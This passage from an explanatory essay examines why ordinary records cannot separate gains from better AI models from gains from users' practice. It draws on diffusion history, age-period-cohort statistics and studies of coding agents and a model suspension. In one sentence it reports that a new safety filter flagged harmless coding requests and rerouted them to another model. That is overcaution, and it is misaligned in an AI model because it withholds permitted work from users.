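| New tool, first day | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| New tool, after full practice | 1.14 | 1.14 |

Switching to the new tool immediately raises the novice's output and lowers the expert's. An expert who cares mostly about the next few weeks might refuse to switch and never produce more than 0.95, while the novice switches and overtakes them. Jovanovic and Nyarko show that someone can be so good with one technology that switching is never worthwhile. They also show that workers lose more expertise when the leap to the new technology is bigger.

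Under the definitions used for the accountancy firm, the expert's interaction is larger than the total gain. The model effect is −0.09, the fall from 0.90 to 0.81, and finishing learning the old tool would have added 0.05. The total gain is 0.24, which leaves 0.28 for the interaction. A test on the first day would suggest that the new tool was a mistake.

### How long a technology takes to spread

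The breadth of use has its own literature, and its classic case is corn. Hybrid seed gave American farmers higher yields from the 1930s on, but some states took it up years before others. Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to each area's records:

*P* = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

*P* is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year *t*, and *K* is the ceiling it approaches. The constant *a* sets when the curve starts, and *b* sets how steeply it climbs. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/*b* years. In Iowa *b* was close to 1, so this took a little over four years.

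Griliches separated the time it took for suitable hybrid corn seed to reach farmers from the time farmers then took to adopt it, two delays that look the same in national totals. Breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each region, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell most, so farmers in Alabama could not buy suitable seed until about a decade after farmers in Iowa. Once they could buy it, how fast they adopted it depended largely on how much they stood to earn. Alabama's late adoption therefore doesn't show that its farmers were backward, since for much of that time they had no suitable seed to buy.

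Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, made a similar separation for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Their adoption lag runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, ending roughly where the insurer's lag begins. They inferred the lag from the shape of each country's usage curve. In their model, a late arrival moves the curve to the right and changes how it bends, while light use moves the whole curve down. The average lag was 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

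Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, then separately tracked when technologies arrived in each country and how intensively they were used. Over the past two centuries, the gap in arrival dates between rich and poor countries narrowed, but the gap in intensity of use widened. Late arrival explains a significant part of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the growing gap in the twentieth. Within a firm, the equivalent of arrival is the day the handlers receive a login. That date is easy to record, but the history of earlier technologies suggests that it may explain little about how much the handlers gain.

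### Why gains come late, or start with a loss

Some delays occur after a firm has bought and started using a technology. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David studied the electric motor. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

Early users of electric motors gained little because they changed little else in their factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts alone. The bigger savings came when they put a separate motor on each machine. They could then use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one part of the plant without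 stopping the rest. Owners of serviceable old factories had good reason to wait until the buildings wore out.

Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about 5 percentage points in the 1920s, and David calculated that growth in motor capacity accounted statistically for about half of that. The calculation doesn't separate the effect of the motors from the effect of how people used them. Electricity also became cheaper, and the new factories were better in other ways. David's account is therefore better at explaining the delay than at measuring how much reorganisation raised productivity.

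French cotton spinning changed more abruptly when machinery moved spinners from their homes into factories. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) collected plant records to test whether the need to reorganise delayed the gains. At first, some mills were far more productive than others with the same kind of machinery. Much of the later growth came as the least productive mills disappeared, which an industry's average productivity can't distinguish from workers learning.

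A delay can also come from the way people count output. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) explain the early dip in productivity this way. Accountants count the hours a firm spends on training, new procedures and new software, but usually don't count the procedures as output, so measured productivity falls below true productivity. Later, the procedures help produce goods that accountants do count, but the procedures aren't counted as inputs, so measured productivity growth is too high.

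Suppose the insurer's 400 handlers close 4,000 claims a week. In the first year they spend a tenth of their time on training and rewriting procedures, and close 3,600, so measured productivity falls 10 percent. If the finance director counted that work as output and valued it by the hours it took, total output would be unchanged. In the second year the handlers return to claims full time and close 4,600. Measured productivity is then 28 percent higher than in the first year but 15 percent higher than at the start, and part of that 15 percent is a return on the first year's work.

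Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investment that accompanies computers and software would have put American TFP 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. They inferred the value of this investment from firms' stock market values, so the estimate is sensitive to anything else that raises share prices.

The J-curve would appear in the accounts even if nobody became worse at their job, whereas the loss in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model is a real fall in what the worker produces. A timed test of skilled workers could detect that fall, but it would miss the handlers' lost tenth, because nobody rewrites procedures during a timed test. The 1842 loss at Lowell also depends on whether output is measured per loom or per weaver. Output per loom fell by about 15 percent, but a weaver who went from two looms to three was already producing about a quarter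 more cloth, since three looms at 85 percent of their old output make as much as 2.55 looms did before.

### What carries over to a tool that keeps changing

In principle, a researcher can hold an AI model constant by keeping one version running and tracking how people learn to use it, as Bessen did with the looms. But in ordinary use, suppliers rarely keep a version available for long enough. Lowell's weavers needed more than a year to master a third loom, and suppliers remove some AI models from their products within months. Unless people learn to use AI much faster than the weavers learned, most of the learning curves a firm could plot will end before they flatten.

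Estimates of how much skill survives a change of machine do not transfer from one setting to another. In the invented example above, half of the old uncertainty carried over, and a different value would change the answer completely. Knowing how to check a draft letter against the claim file probably stays useful with a new model, but knowing which phrases made the old one write shorter letters may not. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's theory, workers choose when to switch, so someone with a lot to lose can wait. The insurer's handlers usually can't wait, and the best of them may lose the most when the model changes.

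The 45-year lag is a poor guide to AI because a seed company had to breed a hybrid for each region, while an AI supplier can give every subscriber the same assistant on the same day. The finding that intensity of use can diverge after arrival dates converge seems more relevant. It fits the shallow use that Bick and colleagues found among American workers.

The electric motor is an imperfect precedent for AI because it worked in much the same way for decades after factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. If the insurer designs its claims process around a model that can't read long files, the October model may make part of the design useless, so a cautious manager might reasonably put off the work. Other changes, such as removing an approval step that delays every claim, would help with any model.

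Frequent replacement also makes the date of measurement more important. If each new model made the insurer's best handlers less productive for several weeks, a comparison made in the first week would undervalue the model, and one made two months later would include what the handlers had learned since.

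## Why can ordinary company records not tell the parts apart?

The insurer keeps better records than most firms, including how many claims each handler closed each week, when she first used the AI assistant, and which model was running at the time. The finance director still can't use them to divide the 25 percent gain, because handlers get newer models as they gain practice, and both could have contributed to it.

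### Why the two trends can't be separated

A person's tenure is the time since she began using a tool, which has nothing to do with how long she has worked for the firm. If *t* is the calendar month and *e* is the month in which she started, her tenure is *t* − *e*. Suppose that better models raise her output by *m* percent a month and practice raises it by *p* percent a month. In logarithms, which let percentages add up,

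log output = *a* + *m* × *t* + *p* × (*t* − *e*) = (*a* − *p* × *e*) + (*m* + *p*) × *t*

Here *a* is a constant for her general ability. The first bracket on the right is constant for each handler, so her records can show us only the sum *m* + *p* of the two sources of growth. If her output rises 3 percent a month, the growth could come entirely from the models or entirely from practice. In both cases, if she closes 100 claims in January, she closes 119 in July and 143 the next January. More months of data would give a more precise estimate of the 3 percent, but would not help divide it between models and practice.

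Handlers who started at different times might seem to settle the matter. In December, those who started in January have six more months of practice than those who started in July, and everyone has the same model. If the two groups close equally many claims, practice looks worthless. But that conclusion assumes that the groups are otherwise alike, and the July starters may have had a better beginning, with a written guide and colleagues who could pass on tips. Let *c* be the advantage of starting a month later. Suppose everyone's output rises 3 percent a month, and on any given date all the groups produce the same amount. Each row of this table fits those records exactly:

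| Gain from better models (*m*) | Gain from practice (*p*) | Advantage of starting a month later (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | −2% | −2% |

In the third row, the July starters are better on their first day by exactly enough to make up for having six months less practice. In the last row, handlers get worse with time, perhaps because they stop checking the assistant's drafts, and people who start later are also less suited to the tool. Anyone who knows the office may find some rows more believable than others, but the records are consistent with all of them.

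### Age, period and cohort

Statisticians faced this problem long before AI. A person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so researchers can't fully separate the effects of age, period (the current year) and cohort (the year of birth). Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, trace the modern version of the problem to medical research in the 1930s, when changes in tuberculosis deaths could have come from any of the three. For the insurer, tenure takes the place of age, the calendar month is the period, and the handlers who start in the same month are a cohort.

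Gelman (2009), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, gives an example from American politics. Suppose that since 1948 the whole country has become 1 percent more Democratic each year, that people become 1 percent more Republican with each year of age, and that each birth cohort is 1 percent more Republican than the one born a year earlier. The three trends cancel exactly, so no survey would show them. Gelman thinks this combination makes little political sense, and he would use sensible constraints to choose among the possible explanations, but he accepts that no general method can choose from the data alone.

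No single kind of data avoids the problem, though people often assume one does. Fosse and Winship point out that following a single cohort over time gives the age trend plus the period trend, while comparing people of different ages on one date gives the age trend minus the cohort trend. At the insurer, following the January starters through the year gives *p* + *m*, and comparing them with the July starters in December gives *p* − *c*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *m* + *c*. No combination of these figures gives *p* by itself.

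Interactions between models and practice make the parts harder to separate. According to Fosse and Winship, each interaction a researcher adds to the calculation leaves one more quantity that the data can't determine. The accountancy firm's example suggests that these interactions may be large.

If the finance director only wants a forecast, the ambiguity does not matter, because every row of the table predicts another 3 percent next month as long as all the trends continue. She needs to tell the parts apart when she is about to change one of those trends. If she keeps the October model for another year to save money, growth would stop under the first row but would continue at 3 percent a month under the third.

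### Why a comparison group is not enough

Researchers often account for time trends with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received a treatment with the change over the same period in a group that did not. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) shows that the results can be ambiguous when every group eventually receives the treatment. It plots two groups whose outcomes rise in parallel straight lines, although one was treated two periods before the other. The treatment may have had no effect while both groups followed a common trend, or it may have caused the whole rise, if people also responded before it arrived. Statistical software may hide this ambiguity by dropping an arbitrary variable and reporting a trend that results from that choice.

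A group that never gets the treatment removes this ambiguity because it shows the common trend. If some of the insurer's handlers never used the assistant, their output would show the effect of a mild winter with few storm claims. It would not show how much the October model improved on the June one, because those handlers used neither. Comparing users with non-users isolates AI's total contribution, which still grows by *m* + *p*.

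### What the shape of the curve reveals

Only the straight-line parts of the three trends can cancel in this way, so records do contain some information about the split. Fosse and Winship note that the data determine any bends and jumps. Okubo (2026), in *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, proves a similar result for surveys that question the same people repeatedly, where answering can change later answers. Researchers can recover the curvature of that effect if new groups join often enough and overlap for long enough. If new groups join only every fourth round, the data also can't determine patterns that repeat every four rounds.

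Suppose each group of handlers improves by 10 percent in its first month with the assistant, 5 percent in its second and 3 percent a month after that, whatever date it started. New models arrive on the same date for everybody, so they can't explain the larger gains in each group's first two months. The gains total 45 points over 12 months. If practice stops helping after the second month, it accounts for 9 points (7 above the steady rate in the first month and 2 in the second) and the models account for 36. If the models add nothing, practice accounts for all 45. As long as neither practice nor the models have a negative trend, practice's share is between 20 and 100 percent.

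Bounds like these are wide. Assuming that learning ends after two months would narrow them to a single figure. Learning curves usually do flatten, but Okubo shows that average results can't establish that an effect has levelled off, since a steady climb has no more curvature than a flat line. At Lowell, learning went on for far longer than two months. The assumption that models never make people worse could also fail for a few weeks after each replacement.

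### The same error in learning curves

Engineers who use Wright's curve plot cost against the total number of units produced so far, rather than time. Time still affects the calculation, because output grows over time. The economist William Nordhaus explains this difficulty in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), a critique of learning curves in energy and climate models.

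Suppose cost falls for two reasons. Learning lowers it as cumulative output *Q* rises, at a rate set by *b*, and outside progress lowers it by *h* a year whether or not anybody learns:

log *C* = constant − *b* × log *Q* − *h* × *t*

If cumulative output grows at a steady rate *g*, then log *Q* = constant + *g* × *t*, so *t* equals log *Q* divided by *g*, plus a constant. Putting that into the first equation gives

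log *C* = constant − (*b* + *h*/*g*) × log *Q*

An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output and reads the slope as the learning effect *b* is actually measuring *b* + *h*/*g*, where *h* is the annual rate of outside progress and *g* is the annual growth of output. With *b* = 0.1, *h* = 3 percent and *g* = 10 percent, the measured slope is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Each doubling of output then seems to cut cost by 24 percent (2 to the power of −0.4 is 0.76), although learning alone cuts it by only 7 percent. The difference arises because output growing at 10 percent takes about seven years to double, and the analyst attributes those seven years of outside progress to experience.

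The error is larger when output grows more slowly, because each doubling then takes longer. The apparent saving per doubling is 13 percent when output grows by 30 percent and 38 percent when it grows by 5 percent, so people seem to learn fastest in the activity where they gain experience most slowly.

*h* is likely to be large for AI tools. Suppose newer models cut the time per claim at a rate of 30 percent a year, while the total number of claims that handlers have processed with AI doubles every year. If *b* is still 0.1, each doubling seems to save 31 percent of the time per claim. A manager who believed that figure might expect the same saving from each doubling after freezing the model, but she would get only 7 percent.

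Adding the date to the calculation doesn't help if output grows at a perfectly steady rate, because log *Q* and *t* then carry the same information. If growth is only roughly steady, the calculation gives an answer, but small irregularities in the data can change it greatly. That is why Lafond and colleagues wanted wartime output, which didn't follow the usual trend. Learning and progress are easier to separate for a handler who uses the assistant on the same number of claims every week, because the logarithm of her total grows more and more slowly over time. But even then, the calculation can separate them only because the analyst has assumed the exact shape of both.

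### Different people, different work

So far the handlers have been much alike and have done the same work throughout. Ordinary records rarely meet those conditions.

People who adopt a tool early tend to differ from those who adopt it late. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company offered them coding agents, AI tools that do programming work semi-independently. Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34 percent higher odds of trying one of these agents, GitHub's Copilot CLI, than engineers who had been creating none. Among those who tried it, the more active engineers also had 31 percent higher odds of continuing to use it. Comparing early users with everyone else would therefore overstate the tool's effect, because some of the difference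 in output would come from early users having been busier already.

Use also clustered within teams. An engineer had more than three times the odds of trying the agent if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager already used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether engineers copied their peers or similar engineers work near each other. Either way, if a team starts together, its records will mix the tool's effect with whatever else happened to the team that month.

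As later adopters join, the average gain can change even if nobody's own gain does. An earlier study of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that the initial rise in output on open-source projects had disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because use spread from enthusiasts to people who gained less. Anthropic (2026), a study of a million conversations with Claude, shows a similar change in users. The newest users tended to ask for haikus, sports scores and party food, while tasks such as AI research and managing code came from people who had signed up much earlier. Anthropic found that longer-standing users were more successful, but warned that these users were self-selected.

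Tracking the same people over time removes the effect of permanent differences between them, but their work can still change. A claims handler might use the old model only for simple claims, which take her 20 minutes instead of 30. The new model cuts simple claims to 18 minutes and makes AI worth using on complex ones, which take 60 minutes instead of 90 by hand. If half of her AI-assisted claims are now complex, the average time for an AI-assisted claim rises from 20 minutes to 39, although she handles every claim faster than before. Records of only those claims would wrongly suggest that the new model had slowed her down.

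People seem to give better models harder work. Paying users in Anthropic's study chose its strongest models 1.5 percentage points more often for every extra $10 an hour that a type of work pays in the labour market. In a simple comparison of models, the strongest would therefore be doing harder tasks than the others. Anthropic also reports that its coding tool is taking on more complex and more valuable tasks. Melas-Kyriazi, writing for the company behind Cursor, reports that weekly messages per user at 500 companies rose 44 percent between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that included two major model releases. The extra messages could be more of the same work or work that had been out of reach, and we can't tell which from a message count.

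The shift can also be towards less valuable work, such as the "Cadillac tasks" that people do only because AI has made them easy. A related error arises because people choose which parts of a job to give to AI. Estimates from chat transcripts put the time saved at 80 percent, but METR warns that this applies only to the requests people sent, and that the saving across all similar tasks is probably smaller.

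At Microsoft, engineers merged about 50 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they did not use them. The study compared each engineer's own weeks with and without the agents, which is a good way to remove differences in skill. But engineers may use the agents most when they have many small, easy changes to make, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the figure as an association.

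### People who drop out

People who gain little from a tool often stop using it, which can create an apparent learning curve even when nobody has learned anything. Suppose that 100 handlers start using the assistant in January. It makes half of them 20 percent faster from the first day and never helps the other half, so the average gain is 10 percent. By June the second half have stopped using it. The average gain among users is now 20 percent, and a chart of gain against tenure slopes upwards. Anthropic acknowledges that its comparison has this weakness, since it can't observe people who signed up a year earlier and left. Comparing early and late results for only those handlers who still use the assistant in June would remove the false slope, but it would overstate how much the tool helps a typical new starter.

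Dropout can also hide gains. In its 2025 trial, METR let developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. When it repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, many keen users of AI no longer wanted to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it (METR 2026). Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they were holding back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

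In the first trial, developers took 19 percent longer with AI. In the second, the ten who returned took 18 percent less time with it, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks this probably understates the true speed-up, since the missing people and tasks were those with the most to gain. Even an accurate figure would not separate the effect of better tools from that of better use, because the developers got newer tools and had more months to practise between the two trials.

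### What can break the tie

We can separate *m* from *p* only when one changes while the other stays the same. In ordinary records, the sudden release of a new model comes closest to this. Users gain only one day of practice on the day the supplier switches models, so if output jumps on that date among both long-standing and recent users, the model is probably the cause. This method needs daily records and a release that didn't coincide with a change in the harness. It also measures only the immediate effect, before people have adapted to the new model.

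A withdrawal works in reverse. If the supplier removes a model and users go back to a weaker one, capability drops while their practice continues, so the fall in output measures how much the better model was adding for people who had learned to use it. At the accountancy firm, output fell by 6.6 points.

Staggered access can help isolate either cause. If two teams have the same tenure and one gets the new model a month before the other, the difference between them during that month reflects the model. If the firm instead gives the tool itself to different teams at different times, all the teams have the same model on a given date but different amounts of practice. The firm should draw these starting dates by lot, because otherwise keen teams will start first and *c* will be back in the calculation. Even with a lottery, later teams may pick up tips from earlier ones.

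Interruptions in use might also help separate the parts. The Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of employment, interviews a household for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for another four. Okubo shows that the gap makes it possible to distinguish a change that builds up with each interview from one that builds up with each month. Similarly, a handler who returns from eight months of leave has had no practice with the models released while she was away, though she may also have forgotten some of what she knew.

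Assigning models at random is the most dependable approach. If a lottery decides which handlers with the same tenure get the new model in a given month, the difference between the groups is the model effect for people with that much practice. If the firm also keeps one group on the original model all year, that group's improvement is the learning effect, provided that a group without the tool shows no general trend in output. Whether a firm can arrange this depends partly on how long the supplier keeps old models available. The insurer's supplier replaced the model for all 400 handlers at once in March, June and October, so after each date no group remained on the old model to show what practice alone would have added.

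## What does a better model add when the people and their work stay the same?

The most direct way to measure a model effect is to change the model people use without giving them a choice. The US government did this unintentionally in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June at twice the price of its next most advanced model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Three days later, a government order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable the model for every customer to comply, while its other models stayed available. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it was disabled.

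### The 19 days without Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses the suspension to compare the same programmers with and without the better model. Claude Code can add a line to a pull request that names the model behind it, and Hua searched for these lines on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Fable group was 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. The comparison group was 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Opus 4.8 at some point between late May and mid-July but never named Fable 5. The groups looked similar before the release, when projects merged 92.7 percent of the Fable group's pull requests within seven days, against 91.5 percent in a sample of the comparison group.

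The share that projects merge within seven days, or merge rate, was Hua's main outcome. The difference-in-differences calculation treats each pull request's chance of a merge as a sum:

chance of a merge = the developer's usual rate + the day's effect on everyone + the Fable group's extra in that phase

Accounting for each developer's usual rate removes lasting differences between people, and accounting for the day removes anything that affected both groups at once, such as a public holiday. Hua measured the Fable group's gain relative to the suspension, so the effect of access is the average gain over two phases, the three days after the release and the two weeks after the return.

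The suspension changed which models people used. In the three days after the release, 82 percent of the Fable group's pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9 percent did, and 75 percent named Opus 4.8. The merge rate hardly changed. Access to Fable 5 raised it by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −1.4 to +4.3.

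Across all the pull requests that named either model on seven Wednesdays in July and August, Opus 4.8 had a higher merge rate than Fable 5, at 91.7 percent against 89.2. Much of that gap came from differences between the people who chose each model. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, well within the range of chance.

### Five upgrades

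A second analysis covers more people but has a weaker design. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggested comparing code from before and after a model's release, since release dates are public. Hua did this for five upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families, following 1,208 developers who used the old model in the week before an upgrade and the new model in the week after. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects in which a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests.

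| Outcome | Access to Fable 5 | Switching to a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points (−1.4 to +4.3) | −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8) | 0.0 points (−1.9 to +1.8) |
| Failed an automated check | Not estimated | +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) |
| Merged pull requests per week | Not estimated | +2.4% (−4.9% to +10.2%) |

The merge rate fell slightly after all five upgrades, though each fall was small enough to be chance. Developers who did not switch also had slightly lower merge rates after most releases, so the new models did not cause all of the fall. A quality problem in the harness, Claude Code, also affected both the old and new models from 16 to 20 April, just after the release of Opus 4.7.

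The weekly count in the last row compares people who switched with people who kept another Claude model, and it pools six upgrades. It is the outcome closest to what the insurer's finance director means by output, but also the least precise. Anyone who always used the latest Opus model went through four upgrades between April and September 2026. If each had raised merged work by 2.4 percent, the total increase would have been about 10 percent. At the two ends of the interval, merged work would have shrunk by 18 percent or grown by 47 percent. One upgrade's effect in its first week is too small to detect with this many people, so the count does not show that better models leave output unchanged.

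### How much the result can rule out

The merge rate had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, about 95 percent of the switchers' pull requests were merged, and 84 percent of switchers had all of theirs merged. Even a perfect model could have added only about five points. Hua therefore checked outcomes with more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at about 77 percent and did not change. Among developers who had at least one unmerged pull request before the upgrade, those who switched did 1.3 points worse than those who did not, with an interval from −6.9 to +4.3. These results make it unlikely that Hua missed a large gain in the merge rate because it started so high, but they are consistent with a gain of three or four points.

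It is also unclear how well merges measure the quality or speed of the work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, the people who opened them did about 95 percent of the merging themselves, and 90 percent of the pull requests had no approval from anyone else. The typical author merged within half an hour of opening the pull request. A merge here means that the author was satisfied. The merge rate would be the same if a better model cut a three-hour task to one hour or produced code that was easier to maintain. Hua found that developers reverted 0.3 percent of the merged pull requests within 30 days, and the share was the same for both models, but this is weak evidence because there were only 17 reverts in all.

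The study also covers a small and unusual share of the work. Hua could find only pull requests whose descriptions name the model, and about 1 percent of merged Claude Code pull requests do. During the suspension, only 84 of the 253 Fable users who were still opening pull requests opened any that credited Claude. Hua can't tell which tool, if any, wrote the pull requests that didn't credit it. Repeating the calculation on all the pull requests these developers opened gave +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But Fable 5 accounted for 14 percent of those pull requests in the release days and 2 percent after the return, so any effect would be heavily diluted.

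Few of them went back to Fable 5. In the two weeks after it returned, 27 percent of the Fable group's pull requests named it, a third of the earlier share. That could mean that most developers had found it no better. But the product had also become less attractive:

- Subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it. The cap was due to end on 7 July, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a blog about AI tools, records that Anthropic extended it through 19 July, so it covered the whole of the period that Hua studied.
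- A new safety filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- Anthropic released another new model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June.

Since developers used Fable 5 for only part of their work, Hua also estimated its effect on the pull requests that used it, and got +2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0). Access raised the merge rate by roughly 0.7 points in the release days, when Fable 5 wrote most of the group's work, and by roughly 2.2 points after the return, when it wrote about a quarter. If Fable 5 had the same effect on every task, access should have had the larger effect in the release days. The intervals are so wide that noise is the more likely explanation, though developers may have learned by July which tasks deserved the expensive model. In the weeks before the release, when nobody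 had Fable 5, the Fable group's merge rate differed from its level in the suspension by 2.6 points, more than the estimated effect of access.

Fable 5's users had had it for only three days, so its withdrawal could not show how much long-standing users depend on a model. They were still using it the way they had learned to use Opus 4.8. The upgrade study allowed only a week for habits to change. Both therefore measure the model effect when habits stay the same, which makes them comparable to the accountancy firm's 1 point, and they leave out nearly all of the learning effect and the interaction.

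### Work that the older model could already do

Hua attributes the missing gain to developers mostly giving AI agents work that the older model could already do. In an invented example, a programmer has 20 routine tasks and 10 hard ones each week. The old model completes 95 percent of the routine tasks and 20 percent of the hard ones, and the new model completes 96 and 70 percent. The score on a benchmark of these hard tasks would rise by 50 percentage points. But if she hands over only the routine tasks, the new model raises the number completed from 19 to 19.2. If she hands over all 30, the number rises from 21 to 26.2.

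Anthropic surveyed its own staff in 2025 and found that most could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. The engineers said they tended to hand over tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring. In Hua's data, people who switched models did not visibly change what they asked for. Their pull request descriptions stayed about as long, mentioned about as many files, and were no more likely to announce a new feature. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig as saying in August that Fable 5 was incredible but expensive, and that Opus was "good enough" for most of the code needed.

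Fable 5's strengths also would not show in routine work. In its launch announcement, Anthropic claimed that the model's lead over its predecessors grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Its best example came from the payments company Stripe, an early customer, which reported that Fable 5 had changed a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic, which sells the model, chose the example. Even if the report is entirely accurate, a count of merged pull requests might record two months of work as only a few units.

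Other evidence fits less well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, found that 73 percent match the model to the difficulty of the task, while 27 percent usually take the default. Developers who match models to tasks would give a stronger model harder work, at least some of the time. In a sample from 54 developers who used both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, pull requests naming Fable 5 changed about 16 percent more lines, but the interval runs from 9 percent fewer to 48 percent more, which is too wide to show whether the tasks were bigger. Pull request descriptions are also a rough guide to difficulty, since a subtle bug and a trivial one can both take two sentences to describe.

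The reasons developers gave in the survey for not delegating suggest how much a better model could change. They worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be quicker or easier (59 percent), when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill (51 percent), and when correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the task (38 percent). A more reliable model needs less correction, so it should reduce the 38 percent and, to some extent, the 59 percent, but it gives developers no reason to stop practising their skills.

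Hua also suspects that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing, because passing a project's tests is a small part of an engineer's job. Handing over harder work would help if developers are too cautious, but not if the benchmarks are the problem. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody in it was made to hand over harder work.

### When the researcher chooses the work

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did not give workers that choice. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did one of nine tasks, such as revising an error-filled report on a Greek factory investment, testing whether a product change had worked, evaluating a supplier's contract or making presentation slides. Merali recruited most of them through an online research platform and rejected about 90 percent of applicants. Nearly half of the participants had at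 least five years' experience. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15, plus another $15 if expert graders scored their submission at least 5 out of 7.

Participants were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Everyone with AI used the same plain chat website and had one practice attempt. This design varies the model while keeping the people, the work and the harness the same.

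Merali found that each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent, or about two minutes. Time fell by 10.7 percent a year for analysis and writing tasks, but by only 4.8 percent, and possibly zero, for "agentic" tasks, which need several steps with other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. As Merali acknowledges, a chat window that can't open a spreadsheet is a poor way to test agentic tasks, so the lower figure may reflect the interface more than the models.

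Two things can make a newer model better. Its developer can train it with more computing power (compute), or can use that compute more cleverly, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Merali separated them as follows:

1. Task time fell by 8.3 percent a year in total.
2. Among people who used AI, it fell by about 6.1 percent for every tenfold increase in the compute used to train their model.
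3. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, which is roughly 0.8 of a tenfold increase, so compute accounts for about 4.8 percent a year.
4. The remaining 3.5 percent is the share of algorithmic progress.

The paper's abstract gives the split as 56 percent compute and 44 percent algorithms, and its discussion section gives 58 and 42. The difference doesn't matter, because the margin of error in step 2 allows compute to have saved anywhere from a negative amount to 14 percent a year, so the data hardly constrain the split.

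The 8 percent figure mixes the benefit of having a newer model with the benefit of having any model. Merali dated each model by the number of months between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and its own, and gave participants without AI a date of zero. Suppose that every model cut a 25-minute task to 22.5 minutes, that a third of the participants had no AI, and that the rest used models with release dates spread evenly over 30 months. A line fitted to all the results would show task time falling by about 4 percent a year, even though newer models saved no more time than older ones.

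The paper's results on quality suggest that this is a real problem. With the no-AI group included, grades on the analysis and writing tasks rose by about 0.4 points a year. Among people who had AI, grades did not rise with model size. The first comparison uses release date and the second uses training compute, but the most likely explanation is that the improvement came from having AI rather than from having a bigger model. When the time results are also limited to AI users, what remains is the 6.1 percent from step 2, which could be due to chance.

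Better models did not raise the quality of the work people produced with them. Merali also graded what the models wrote by themselves, and those grades rose by half a point with every tenfold increase in compute. The best models averaged over 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.5. People who worked with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. A participant who had submitted the best model's draft unchanged would probably have earned the bonus. People had only one practice attempt, which gave them little chance to find out how good their model was, so this may be the clearest case in the literature of users' habits keeping results flat while the model improves. It also fits Hua's finding that a higher score doesn't guarantee better finished work, even though users here could not choose easy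 tasks.

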